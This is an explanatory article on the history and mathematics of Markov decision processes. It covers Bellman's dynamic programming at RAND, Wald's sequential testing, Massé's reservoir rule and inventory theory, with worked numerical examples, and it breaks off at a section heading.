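# From Dynamic Programming at RAND to Reward-Maximizing Agents

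## What is a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequential decision problem, in which someone makes a series of choices and each choice affects what they can gain later. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and the gain or loss at each step. Solving an MDP means finding a rule for choosing actions that gains as much as possible over time.

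The model's name goes back to Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), a survey written before the model had its name, gives examples such as planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery, and buying stock for department stores and military depots. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, solves a sequential decision problem by relating its value now to the value of the problem that remains after one step. Planners took up the model in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan the work of armed forces, firms and public bodies. Since the 1980s it has also been the standard description of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns how to act from rewards through trial and error.

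### The parts of the model

The state, s, is the information that, given the next action, is enough to predict what follows. An action, a, is a choice open to the decision maker in that state. After acting, the decision maker receives a reward, which is a single number (negative if the step causes a loss), and enters a new state, s′, which may depend on chance. The expected reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′.

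In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of the agent's reward, even when the agent knows exactly how that calculation works.

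"Markov" means that the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include any part of the past that makes a difference to the future. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, gives the example of a factory machine that produces items, some of them defective, and sometimes breaks down. The chance of trouble depends on how many items the machine has produced since each of its weak points was last inspected, so knowing that it is running is not enough to predict what it will do. Bellman therefore took as the state a list of these counts, one for each weak point. Including history in this way can make the number of states very large. Five weak points with counts from 0 to 99 already give ten billion states. If the decision maker sees only part of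 the state, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, which is far harder to solve.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Bellman argued in 1954 that planning a full schedule of future choices requires more information than necessary, because a decision maker only needs to know what to do in the current state, whatever it turns out to be. For example, the operator of a machine may have to decide at each of fifty steps whether to repair it if it is worn. There are 2⁵⁰ (more than a thousand trillion) ways to make that choice separately for every step, but a policy based only on the machine's state requires making it just once.

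What the policy should make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is the number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of reward is multiplied for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first one counts for about 35 percent of its full value. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. Discounting is unnecessary when the horizon is a fixed number of steps, but when it is infinite, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. One of several reasons people have offered for discounting is that the process may end. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads 1 − γ as the probability that it ends after the present step, so a γ of 0.9 suits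 a decision maker who expects to go on for about ten steps. Bellman's 1957 paper compared policies by their average cost per item over a long run, without discounting.

The value function gives the expected return from starting in each state and following a given policy. Because value includes later rewards as well as the immediate one, a step that brings a loss can still be the right one if it leads to a state with a high value.

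*General agents contain world models*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, uses the term "controlled Markov process" for a Markov decision process without the reward and the discount factor γ. Such a process describes what each action would bring about, but without the reward and γ there are no grounds for preferring one action to another.

### A machine that wears out

A simplified version of Bellman's factory problem gives a small example. A machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine takes one step, costs 5 and makes it good.

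| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good (0.8) or worn (0.2) |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn (1.0) |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Good (1.0) |

The only decision is what to do with a worn machine. The next reward is 4 for running it and −5 otherwise, so a decision maker with γ = 0, who considers only the next reward, would keep running it forever.

With γ = 0.9, the later steps count too. The starting policy is never to repair, so a worn machine earns 4 at every step forever, and its value is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

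For the best policy there is no such shortcut, because the value of a worn machine depends on the value of a good one, and the other way round. The Bellman equation puts that dependence to use. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the weighted value of the next state. When the aim is the best possible policy, the equation takes whichever action makes this sum largest:

V(s) = the maximum over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

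The sign Σ stands for adding up over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability. For the machine this comes to two equations:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 V(worn) and −5 + 0.9 V(good)

Suppose that repairing is the better choice, so that V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(good). Substituting this into the upper equation gives V(good) = 9.1 + 0.882 V(good). Hence V(good) = 9.1/0.118, or about 77.1, and V(worn) is about 64.4. The supposition holds, because running the worn machine for one more step before repairing it would bring 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, which is less than 64.4.

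So a worn machine is worth 64.4 to an owner who repairs it and 40 to one who never does. Repairing worn machines also raises the value of a good one from 61.4 to 77.1, because its value includes what will happen once it wears out.

The equation also exposes a policy that leaves room for improvement. Take the values that go with never repairing, 61.4 and 40, and ask what a single repair would bring: −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3. That is more than 40, so these values do not satisfy the equation and the policy behind them is not the best. (Policy iteration makes a procedure of this check, switching to the better action and valuing the new policy until no switch helps.)

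Changing only the reward can change the best policy. If the price of a repair rises from 5 to 16, the machine wears out exactly as before, but the best policy is now never to repair it. This becomes the best policy once the price passes about 15.3.

### Solving larger problems

Two equations can be solved with school algebra. For larger problems, dynamic programming offers value iteration. This method starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. If the first guess is zero everywhere, the values after n rounds are the best expected returns with n steps left.

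| Steps left | Value if good | Value if worn | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | Run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | Run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 11.1 | Repair |
| 10 | 51.8 | 39.1 | Repair |
| 50 | 76.7 | 64.0 | Repair |
| No limit | 77.1 | 64.4 | Repair |

A repair is narrowly worthwhile with three steps left (11.1 against 10.8), but not with one or two. A policy for a short finite horizon may therefore have to depend on the number of steps left as well as the machine's state. With an infinite horizon, the step number doesn't matter, because the future from a given state looks the same at every step. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), states the general result that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one best policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state.

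The rounds settle down because each one brings any two guesses at the values closer together. When two guesses that differ by at most d in any state go through the right-hand side of the equation, the rewards are the same for both and cancel out. Neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can make the gap wider than d. The discount factor then shrinks the gap, so the new guesses differ by at most 0.9d. With enough rounds, any two guesses converge to the same values, so the equation has exactly one solution and value iteration finds it. Ding gives the proof for any γ below 1. If the guesses start at zero, 64 rounds are enough to bring both of the machine's values within 0.1 of the true ones.

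Most practical problems can't be solved exactly this way. According to Sutton and Barto, an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the transition probabilities and rewards, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property, and these conditions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and last conditions, since its rules are exact and the board shows everything that matters, but it has about 10²⁰ states, too many to work through one at a time. When the probabilities are unknown, as Murphy explains, RL replaces dynamic programming and works from samples of experience. Many RL methods estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For the worn machine, Q is 62.0 for running and 64.4 for repairing, so someone with those two numbers could correctly choose to repair it without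 knowing anything about how machines wear out.

### The problem, the method and the system that acts

"The MDP" can mean any of three things, which causes a good deal of confusion. The first is a model of a problem, given as a table of states, actions, rewards and probabilities. The second is a method for solving the problem, such as value iteration or Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience. The third is whatever carries out the policy in the factory.

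That last item can be very simple. The best policy for the machine is "if worn, repair", which fits on a card. A worwho follows the card gets the highest possible expected return, and so would a switch wired to a wear sensor. Neither needs the rewards, the discount factor or the value 64.4 to follow the policy. Somebody worked those out beforehand, but a correct guess would have given the same policy.

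The statement that an agent maximizes reward can mean that its behavior scores highest by a certain measure, or that the agent itself keeps track of the measure and works out how to score more. Only the first meaning fits the card. Writers on MDPs disagree about whose measure it is. Sutton and Barto describe collecting as much reward as possible as the agent's goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead treats the reward function and discount factor as representing a designer's preferences, while the agent just implements a policy. This second description plainly fits the machine better, because the money is the owner's. Which one better fits a program that has learned its policy from rewards is an open question, and examining the MDP won't settle it, because the MDP is the same either way.

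The formalism does little to define what an agent is. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. They argue that Q-learning is not such a model, since it is only one of many procedures an agent might run on.

People nevertheless often describe agents in these terms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists three assumptions that come with this practice: the environment is an MDP, learning is a search for the best policy, and maximizing a single number defines the agent. These are easy to accept for a machine shop. Two labels may well capture everything relevant about the machine, its odds of wearing out may stay the same for years, repair bills and earnings are both sums of money,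 and the owner is separate from the machine that wears out. None of these conditions is guaranteed for an animal, a government or a program operating in the world, so describing one of them this way means assuming that similar conditions hold.

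## How were sequential decisions solved before Bellman?

Statisticians and planners were solving particular sequential decision problems in the 1940s, before Bellman had a general method. Some came from weapons testing in the Second World War, where every test shot used up ammunition and somebody had to decide when to stop firing. Others came from running reservoirs and storing spare parts.

### When to stop testing

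The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University did mathematical work for the American armed forces during the war. The Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs, A and B, by firing them in pairs and recording which did better. Milton Friedman, an economist in the group, later described the standard procedure in a passage reproduced in a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman. A statistician would fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, then judge A superior if it won more than 53 percent of them and B superior if A won less than 47 percent. Any result in between was inconclusive.

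Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy objected that firing a fixed number of test rounds could waste ammunition, because an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously better. Factory inspectors also wanted to stop tests early. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historian's account, gives the invented example of an inspector who fires 1,000 shells from a lot of 50,000 and rejects the lot if five fail. The inspector can stop at the fifth failure, because the lot is already rejected. But inspectors also felt entitled to stop when the failure rate so far was very high or very low, and the Navy asked whether this was legitimate and what the rule should be. Checking the results after every shot is risky because it gives the inspector many chances to be misled by a lucky run.

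Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, suspected that a test designed for early stopping could beat the standard one on average, even if it did worse when run to full length. They doubted they could work out the mathematics quickly enough, so they took the idea to the mathematician Abraham Wald. In recollections quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis describes Wald as unenthusiastic at first. The next day Wald phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the usual ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

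Sampling in stages predated Wald's theory. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig worked on two-stage inspection in 1929, in which the inspector took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and Bartky extended the idea to many stages in 1943. Wald's theory let the inspector reconsider after every item.

### Wald's two thresholds

Wald's sequential probability ratio test chooses between two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, the probability of all the results so far if H₁ is true divided by their probability if H₀ is true. If the ratio rises to an upper threshold, A, the tester accepts H₁. If it falls to a lower threshold, B, the tester accepts H₀. Otherwise, the tester takes another observation.

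The thresholds depend on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. Let α be the acceptable chance of rejecting H₀ when it is true, and β the acceptable chance of rejecting H₁ when it is true. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, gives Wald's approximations:

A = (1 − β)/α

B = β/(1 − α)

The formula for A follows from the stopping rule. Any series of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Summing over all such series shows that the chance of accepting H₁ when it is true (1 − β) must be at least A times the chance of accepting it when it is false (α). If the ratio always landed exactly on A, 1 − β would equal Aα, but it usually overshoots a little, so the formula is approximate. The same argument gives the formula for B.

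Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 if H₁ is true and 0.2 if H₀ is true. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 and each tail divides it by 4, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. If both error rates are to be 5 percent, the thresholds A and B are 19 and 1/19. A lead of two heads gives a ratio of 16, which is not enough, and a lead of three gives 64. The tester therefore stops when either side leads by three. Because 64 is well above 19, the actual error rate is 1 in 65, or about 1.5 percent, which is lower than required. The test takes just under five tosses on average. A test with a fixed number of tosses would need 11 to get its error rate that low.

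In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the average reduction from a fixed sample is 50 percent or more in many cases. Wang (2026) found exact bounds on the reduction for a continuous version of the problem, in which the tester watches a randomly fluctuating quantity to learn which way it is drifting. When the limits on the two kinds of error are equal, the reduction is between 36 and 75 percent.

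Schneeweiss points out that inspecting items one at a time is often expensive, so sequential sampling is worthwhile mainly when each inspection is costly, as when it destroys the item. The saving is also smaller when the share of defective items is neither very low nor very high, which is where a buyer most needs protection. Sequential sampling has since become important in clinical trials, for ethical reasons.

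### From error rates to losses

The test takes the two error rates as given. Wald's broader theory, which he began in 1939 and set out in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), starts instead from the losses that decisions cause. In Schneeweiss's notation, W(θ, d) is the loss from making decision d when θ is the true state. A decision function, δ, is a rule that gives a decision for any possible data. Its risk, r(θ, δ), is the expected loss from using that rule when θ is true. In a sequential problem, the rule also says when to stop, and the risk includes the cost of the observations.

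Suppose a wrong verdict about the coin costs 100 and each toss costs 5. One rule is to toss once and go by the result. Its risk is 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25, whichever way the coin is biased. Another is to declare the coin biased towards heads without tossing it. Its risk is 0 if the declaration is true and 100 if it isn't. Each rule has the lower risk for one of the two possible biases, so the risks alone don't determine which rule to use.

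A Bayes solution gives each possibility a prior probability and chooses the rule with the lowest average risk. If the two biases are equally likely, the average risk is 25 for tossing once and 50 for guessing. If the tester is already 90 percent sure that the coin favors heads, the average risk of guessing falls to 10, so guessing is better. A minimax solution uses no prior and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. Of these two rules, tossing once is the minimax choice, because its worst-case risk is 25, compared with 100 for guessing.

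Wald treated a statistical problem as a game in which the statistician's loss is the gain of an opponent called Nature. Under suitable conditions, the minimax solution is the Bayes solution for the prior that is worst for the statistician. Someone with no real prior can therefore still find the most cautious rule by doing the Bayes calculation with that worst prior.

### Working back from the last toss

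The remaining practical problem was to find the best stopping rule among a vast number of candidates. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studied a decision maker who can at any stage either stop and act or pay for more information. The economist Kenneth Arrow knew Wald's work first-hand and later called Wald and Harold Hotelling's statistics courses "superb" (Arrow, 2009).

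The 1949 paper made clear how to solve such problems by backward induction, a method that is harder to make out in Wald's own work, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008). The method begins with a truncated problem, in which the decision maker may take at most N observations. After the last one, only the verdict remains to be chosen, so its expected loss is easy to calculate. The decision maker uses that loss to compare stopping with continuing at the stage before, then repeats the comparison for each earlier stage back to the start.

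In the coin problem, suppose the two biases were equally likely and the first toss came up heads. The coin now favors heads with probability 0.8, so stopping has an expected loss of 20. If only one more toss is allowed, there are two cases to consider:

- Another head has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It would make the tester 94 percent sure, with an expected loss of 5.88.
- A tail has a probability of 0.32. It would cancel out the first toss and leave the tester guessing, with an expected loss of 50.

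The expected loss from tossing is therefore 5 + 0.68 × 5.88 + 0.32 × 50 = 25, and the tester should stop. The extra toss is useless because no result would give the tester a reason to change the verdict. A head would confirm it, and a tail would only make it as likely to be wrong as right.

If two more tosses are allowed, the tester no longer has to guess after a tail. He or she can toss again and go by the result, which lowers the expected loss from 50 to 25. After a second head it is still best to stop. The expected loss from tossing is now 5 + 0.68 × 5.88 + 0.32 × 25 = 17, less than the 20 from stopping. The second toss is worthwhile only because a third might follow it, so a tester who looked just one toss ahead would stop too soon.

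| Further tosses allowed | Loss if stopping | Loss if tossing | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | Stop |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | Toss |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | Toss |
| 4 | 20 | 16.0 | Toss |
| No limit | 20 | 15.6 | Toss |

With no limit on the number of tosses, the best rule is to continue until one side leads by two, when the likelihood ratio is 16 or 1/16. This is Wald's test again, but the thresholds now come from the losses and the cost of a toss. If a toss cost more than about 7.3, the best rule would be to stop after the first one.

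Coleman's lecture writes this kind of problem as a Bellman equation. Given the tester's current belief, the lowest expected loss is the smallest of three numbers: the expected loss from one verdict, the expected loss from the other, and the cost of another observation plus the expected loss after updating the belief on its result. The state is the tester's belief about the coin's bias, because the tester never sees the bias itself. Using the belief as the state also shortens the calculation. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible totals of heads, and sequences with the same total lead to the same belief.

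### Reservoirs and spare parts

Planners faced the same kind of choice when they had to decide how much of a resource to keep for later. In *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique*, the French engineer Pierre Massé (1944) set out a method for operating hydroelectric reservoirs. He had met the problem in the first months of the war with Germany, when coal was very short. Klein (2007) explains in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* that the managers of the electricity network had to decide each month how much water to release. Releasing water saved coal at once, while keeping it might save coal later but could waste water if heavy rain overfilled the reservoir.

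The hardest decision came at the end of summer, since about three autumns in four were wet. If a wet autumn would fill the reservoir anyway, water kept back in September is useful only in the one year in four when autumn is dry. Keeping it therefore makes sense only if it would save more than four times as much coal in a dry autumn as it would if used in September.

Massé's rule was to release more water as long as the next unit was worth more in the turbines than it was expected to be worth in the reservoir. The expected worth was hard to calculate because it depended on future rain, future demand and every later release decision. Massé assumed some value for the water left at a distant date and worked backward from there, month by month. The further back the calculation went, the less this assumed value mattered, because an extra unit of water stops making any difference once the reservoir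 has overflowed or run dry. He measured everything in the coal needed to produce the same energy, and in 1944 he did not discount later savings. He used a colleague's finding that monthly inflows followed a simple Markov chain, with each month's flow depending on the previous month's.

Arrow returned to sequential problems in the summer of 1950, when the Office of Naval Research brought a group to RAND to study military stocks. By one estimate from 1953, the Navy had to keep records on more than three million different items. With the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician Theodore Harris, Arrow wrote *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), which studied a rule many businesses already followed. A storekeeper waits until the stock falls to a level s and then orders enough to bring it up to S. With s = 3 and S = 10, a storekeeper with four spare parts does nothing, and one with three orders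 seven more. Each order has a fixed cost, so replacing every part as it is used would be wasteful.

The best levels of s and S depend on the costs of ordering and storage, the penalty for running out, and the probabilities of different levels of demand. As Klein recounts, the three authors defined the total expected loss from a stock of y by relating it to the loss one period later. In simplified form:

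L(y) = l(y) + γ × the expected value of L for the next period's stock

Here l(y) is the loss expected in the present period, and γ is a discount factor based on the market rate of interest. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation for a fixed policy. It contains no choice between actions, because the paper takes the two-level rule as given and looks only for the best s and S. It suggests finding these by numerical methods but does not work through an example. In 1960 Herbert Scarf proved that, under certain assumptions about costs, no other kind of rule does better.

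| Problem | State | Choice | What is uncertain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Belief about the lot | Accept, reject or test another item | Next test result | Wrong verdicts, cost of testing |
| Reservoir | Water level and latest inflow | How much to release | Rain and demand | Coal burned, shortages |
| Inventory | Stock on hand | How much to order | Demand | Ordering, storage, shortages |

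The French and American work was independent. Massé did not know about Wald's wartime research, and Arrow's group had not seen Massé's paper by 1950. In a 1957 address that Klein quotes, Arrow named Massé and Wald as sources of the principle behind dynamic programming and credited Bellman as the first to see how general it was.

### What the client had to supply

All these methods need known probabilities. Wald's test requires the exact chance of each result under both hypotheses, Massé relied on statistical studies of river flows, and *Optimal Inventory Policy* assumes a known distribution of demand. Other researchers with Navy funding soon extended the inventory work to unknown distributions. A minimax solution removes the need for a prior but not for the other probabilities. Errors in these can lead to many more wrong decisions. Someone who stops tossing the coin when one side leads by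 two expects to be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If the coin actually lands heads 60 percent of the time, not 80, they will judge it biased towards tails in about 31 percent of cases.

The methods also require every kind of loss to be measured on a single scale. Massé could use coal as the unit when the choice was between burning it now and burning it later, but he also had to put a value on a power cut. The Navy had to express the penalty for lacking a part in wartime in the same units as the cost of shelf space. The calculation can't supply that figure, and the answer may depend heavily on it. If the penalty for a wrong verdict about the coin were 15 instead of 100, the best policy would be to guess without tossing it.

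Someone outside the calculation had to set the losses. A mathematician could tell the Navy when to reorder a part only after the Navy had said how bad it would be to run out. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, let the investigator decide what risks of error were acceptable. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, describes military clients who wanted rules of action they could apply. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* adds that wartime mathematicians used models to make explicit the assumptions on which officers were already making decisions, and did not regard these models as strictly true pictures of combat.

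## What did Bellman work out at RAND?

In the summer of 1949, Richard Bellman was an associate professor of mathematics at Stanford University and a consultant at RAND. He asked a colleague there, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes, RAND's term for sequential decision problems. Bellman tells the story in his autobiography, and *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) reprints the passages that cover these years.

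Wald, Massé and Arrow's group had each solved particular problems of this kind, and Bellman wanted a method that would cover them all. In *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1953) describes the aim as translating questions about policies and schedules into functional equations. The unknown in a functional equation is a whole function rather than a number. Solving the Bellman equation, for example, means finding a value for every state.

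In 1952 Bellman gave up his tenured post to work at RAND full time. He had wanted to do analytic number theory since he was sixteen, but had decided that he didn't know enough, and that mathematics itself was possibly not advanced enough. The operations research society INFORMS, in *Richard Bellman at RAND*, counts more than 300 RAND documents that he wrote between 1948 and 1967.

### The name

According to the autobiography, Bellman's first task at RAND in the fall of 1950 was to find a name for this work. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, supposedly turned red and lost his temper when people used the word "research", and Bellman wanted to hide from him that he was doing mathematics at the Air Force's expense. He settled on "dynamic programming", a name that "not even a Congressman could object to". He chose "programming" because he thought "planning" was a bad word too, and "dynamic"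 because it suggested change over time and he could not think of a way to use it as an insult.

The dates do not fit. Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953, and George Marshall held the post in the fall of 1950. The name was also in print before Wilson took office. The bibliography of Bellman's 1954 survey lists a 1952 paper called "On the theory of dynamic programming", which, according to the historian Judy Klein, John von Neumann had passed to the National Academy of Sciences that June. Even 1950 may be too early for the name, since Klein says a 1951 memorandum described a method that had no name yet. A memorial tribute, Golomb's *Richard E. Bellman 1920-1984*, dates the invention of dynamic programming to 1953, which the 1952 paper rules out. Bellman published his version more than thirty years after the events. He may well have wanted an inoffensive name, but Wilson can't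 have been the reason.

"Programming" referred mainly to planning, not to computers, whose instructions people then called "code". The armed forces called their plans and schedules programs, and Bellman had come across George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for Air Force planning, at RAND in 1948. So the word would have hidden nothing from the Air Force. It may have been useful with other audiences, since Klein explains that Americans strongly associated government planning with fascism and communism.

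### Two gold mines and one machine

In the summer of 1951 Bellman worked on a problem that he later published as a puzzle about gold. Someone owns two mines and only one digging machine. Anaconda contains an amount x of gold and Bonanza an amount y. Each time the machine works in Anaconda, it has a probability p₁ of digging up a fixed fraction r₁ of the remaining gold and staying intact. Otherwise it digs up nothing and breaks down for good. Bonanza has its own probability p₂ and fraction r₂. After each success the owner can choose either mine again. What policy gives the most gold on average before the machine breaks?

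The state is the amount of gold left in each mine. Let f(x, y) be the expected total under the best policy. If the owner starts with Anaconda, then with probability p₁ there is a gain of r₁x, and the machine can go on working with (1 − r₁)x left in Anaconda and y in Bonanza. If the machine breaks, there is nothing more to add. The same reasoning applies to Bonanza, so:

f(x, y) = the larger of p₁[r₁x + f((1 − r₁)x, y)] and p₂[r₂y + f(x, (1 − r₂)y)]

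This is a Bellman equation with the machine's chance of survival in place of the discount factor γ. That chance depends on which mine the owner chooses.

Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, found the best policy by comparing two ways to begin. Working Anaconda and then Bonanza has an expected gain of p₁r₁x + p₁p₂r₂y. Working them in the opposite order gives p₂r₂y + p₁p₂r₁x. Both orders leave the same amounts in the mines, and the machine has the same chance, p₁p₂, of surviving to dig for them. Whatever happens afterwards therefore cancels out of the comparison. Anaconda should come first if

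p₁r₁x + p₁p₂r₂y > p₂r₂y + p₁p₂r₁x

Collecting the terms for each mine gives p₁r₁x(1 − p₂) > p₂r₂y(1 − p₁), and dividing both sides by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) gives the rule:

p₁r₁x/(1 − p₁) > p₂r₂y/(1 − p₂)

Each side is the expected gain from the next operation divided by the chance that the operation will break the machine. If the machine breaks in either mine, the owner loses all future gold, so the best choice is the mine with the most expected gain per unit of risk.

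Suppose Anaconda has 100 units of gold, with p₁ = 0.8 and r₁ = 0.3, and Bonanza has 60 units, with p₂ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.25. The expected gain from the next operation is 24 in Anaconda and 13.5 in Bonanza. But Anaconda is twice as likely to break the machine, so its ratio is 24/0.2 = 120, while Bonanza's is 13.5/0.1 = 135. The owner should start with Bonanza. If the machine survives, Bonanza has less gold left and its ratio falls below 120, so the owner should mine Anaconda next.

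| Operation | Gold in Anaconda | Gold in Bonanza | Anaconda's ratio | Bonanza's ratio | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 135 | Bonanza |
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 120 | 101.3 | Anaconda |
| 3 | 70 | 45 | 84 | 101.3 | Bonanza |
| 4 | 70 | 33.8 | 84 | 75.9 | Anaconda |

An owner who follows the rule gets 73.0 units on average. One who always takes the larger immediate gain gets 70.1.

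Comparing two ways to begin does not fully prove the rule, because a plan might use the same mine many times in a row. Suppose a plan starts with the mine that has the lower ratio. Each success there lowers that ratio further and leaves the other unchanged. If the plan later switches to the better mine, swapping the operations just before and just after the switch would improve it. A plan that never switches is not the best either, because it keeps risking the machine in a nearly empty mine while the other is untouched.

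The rule assumes that the owner can continue until the machine breaks. An owner with time for only one or two operations should use Anaconda for all of them, but one with time for three or more should start with Bonanza. Bellman and Lehman proved that the best choice always matches the rule once enough operations remain.

The same rule works for any number of separate mines, and Bellman hoped it was a general principle. His RAND colleagues Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro found a counterexample. Klein says it has three mines, but according to Bellman and Lehman it has two mines and three choices. In Bellman and Lehman's continuous version of the problem, the third choice works both mines at once. The swapping argument then fails, because using one choice changes how much gold another would yield. Bellman and Lehman could still use the ratios to say when to switch between Bonanza and the joint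 operation. They found no simple rule for switching between Anaconda and the joint operation, because the right moment depends on more than the next gain and the next risk.

### What the gold stood for

Klein traced the puzzle to a RAND study of nuclear war that Edward Quade was directing in the summer of 1951. The study compared bomber types and plans for repeated strikes. The mines were targets, the gold was the damage to them, and the fragile machine was an expensive bomber carrying an atomic bomb through anti-aircraft fire. Bellman used gold mining as a euphemism in his public papers. His autobiography supports this reading, since he wrote there that the gold-mining equation "arose in multi-strike analysis".

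The military problem explains the puzzle's odd features. The machine digs up nothing when it breaks because the analysts gave no credit for a bomber shot down short of its target, even if its bomb would have caused damage where it fell. The shortage of machines corresponds to a shortage of atomic bombs. Quade recalled that planners treated the bombs as free until the Atomic Energy Commission told them to assume a limited number. The material in a bomb had no market price that could help them decide where to use it. Under the ratio rule, they would choose the target with the most expected damage per unit of risk to the bomber.

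The probabilities were a problem, because aircraft had dropped only two atomic bombs in war. RAND had to calculate them. It hired Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1946 to work out the chances that various bombers would evade anti-aircraft missiles, and in 1947 it built a machine to simulate bombing runs. By 1950 Paxson and his colleagues had calculated expected results for more than 400,000 bomber configurations. The inputs to Bellman's equation were therefore the outputs of other models. Small errors in them could change the decision. In the example above, raising Anaconda's probability of success from 0.8 to 0.82 lifts its ratio to 136.7, so it should come first. (A wrong choice costs little when the ratios are this close, but larger errors cost more.)

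The planners also needed a single measure of damage. In a 1951 RAND report, Jacob Marschak and M. R. Mickey proposed valuing damage by the probability of victory it brought. They considered including the expected loss of lives but left it out. Klein notes that one of the Air Force's main criticisms of RAND was that its analysts either ignored the lives of servicemen or put a price on them. The gold-mining equation has no term for a crew, so the only loss when the machine breaks is the gold it might have dug up later.

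### Policies and the principle of optimality

There is in general no simple formula for f(x, y), the expected amount of gold, but there is a very simple rule for what to do. Bellman wrote that he had never seen this before. This result also suited the Air Force, which wanted a rule.

A picture Bellman published in 1961, which Klein reproduces, illustrates the difference between a policy and a schedule. A rabbit runs along a straight line and someone chases it. The calculus of variations, the classical method for finding a best curve, works out the pursuer's whole path in advance. Dynamic programming gives the pursuer a rule for choosing a direction each time they look, based on where the rabbit is. If the rabbit runs at a known, constant speed, the two methods give the same path. If it swerves, the rule is more likely to succeed.

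Bellman noticed that he used the same step to derive every equation, and he called it the principle of optimality. *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1956), a short account for a mathematical newsletter, states that whatever the first state and decision, the later decisions in an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. If they were not, the decision maker could replace them with better ones and improve the whole plan. In the gold-mining problem, this allows the equation to use f for the gold still to come. When Oliver Gross, a RAND colleague, objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman agreed and added that it was "not even precise."

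Whether the principle holds depends on the objective and on what the state includes. Suppose the owner of the mines owes 50 units and cares only about the chance of paying the debt. An owner who has already mined 45 units may need to choose differently from one who has mined none, even if their mines contain the same amounts. The state must therefore include the gold already mined, which Bellman and Lehman added as a third variable for such objectives. They also found, to their surprise, that the amount already mined makes no difference in a continuous version of the two-mine problem, where the machine works in very small steps. There the ratio rule is best for any objective under which more gold is never worse, including the chance of paying off a debt.

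To find the best first move with this principle when one mine holds 100 units and the other 60, the owner needs to know the value of every state that could follow. Bellman therefore solved the problem for all starting amounts at once. This takes more work than solving one case, but the owner then already knows what to do if something unexpected happens.

### Approximation in policy space

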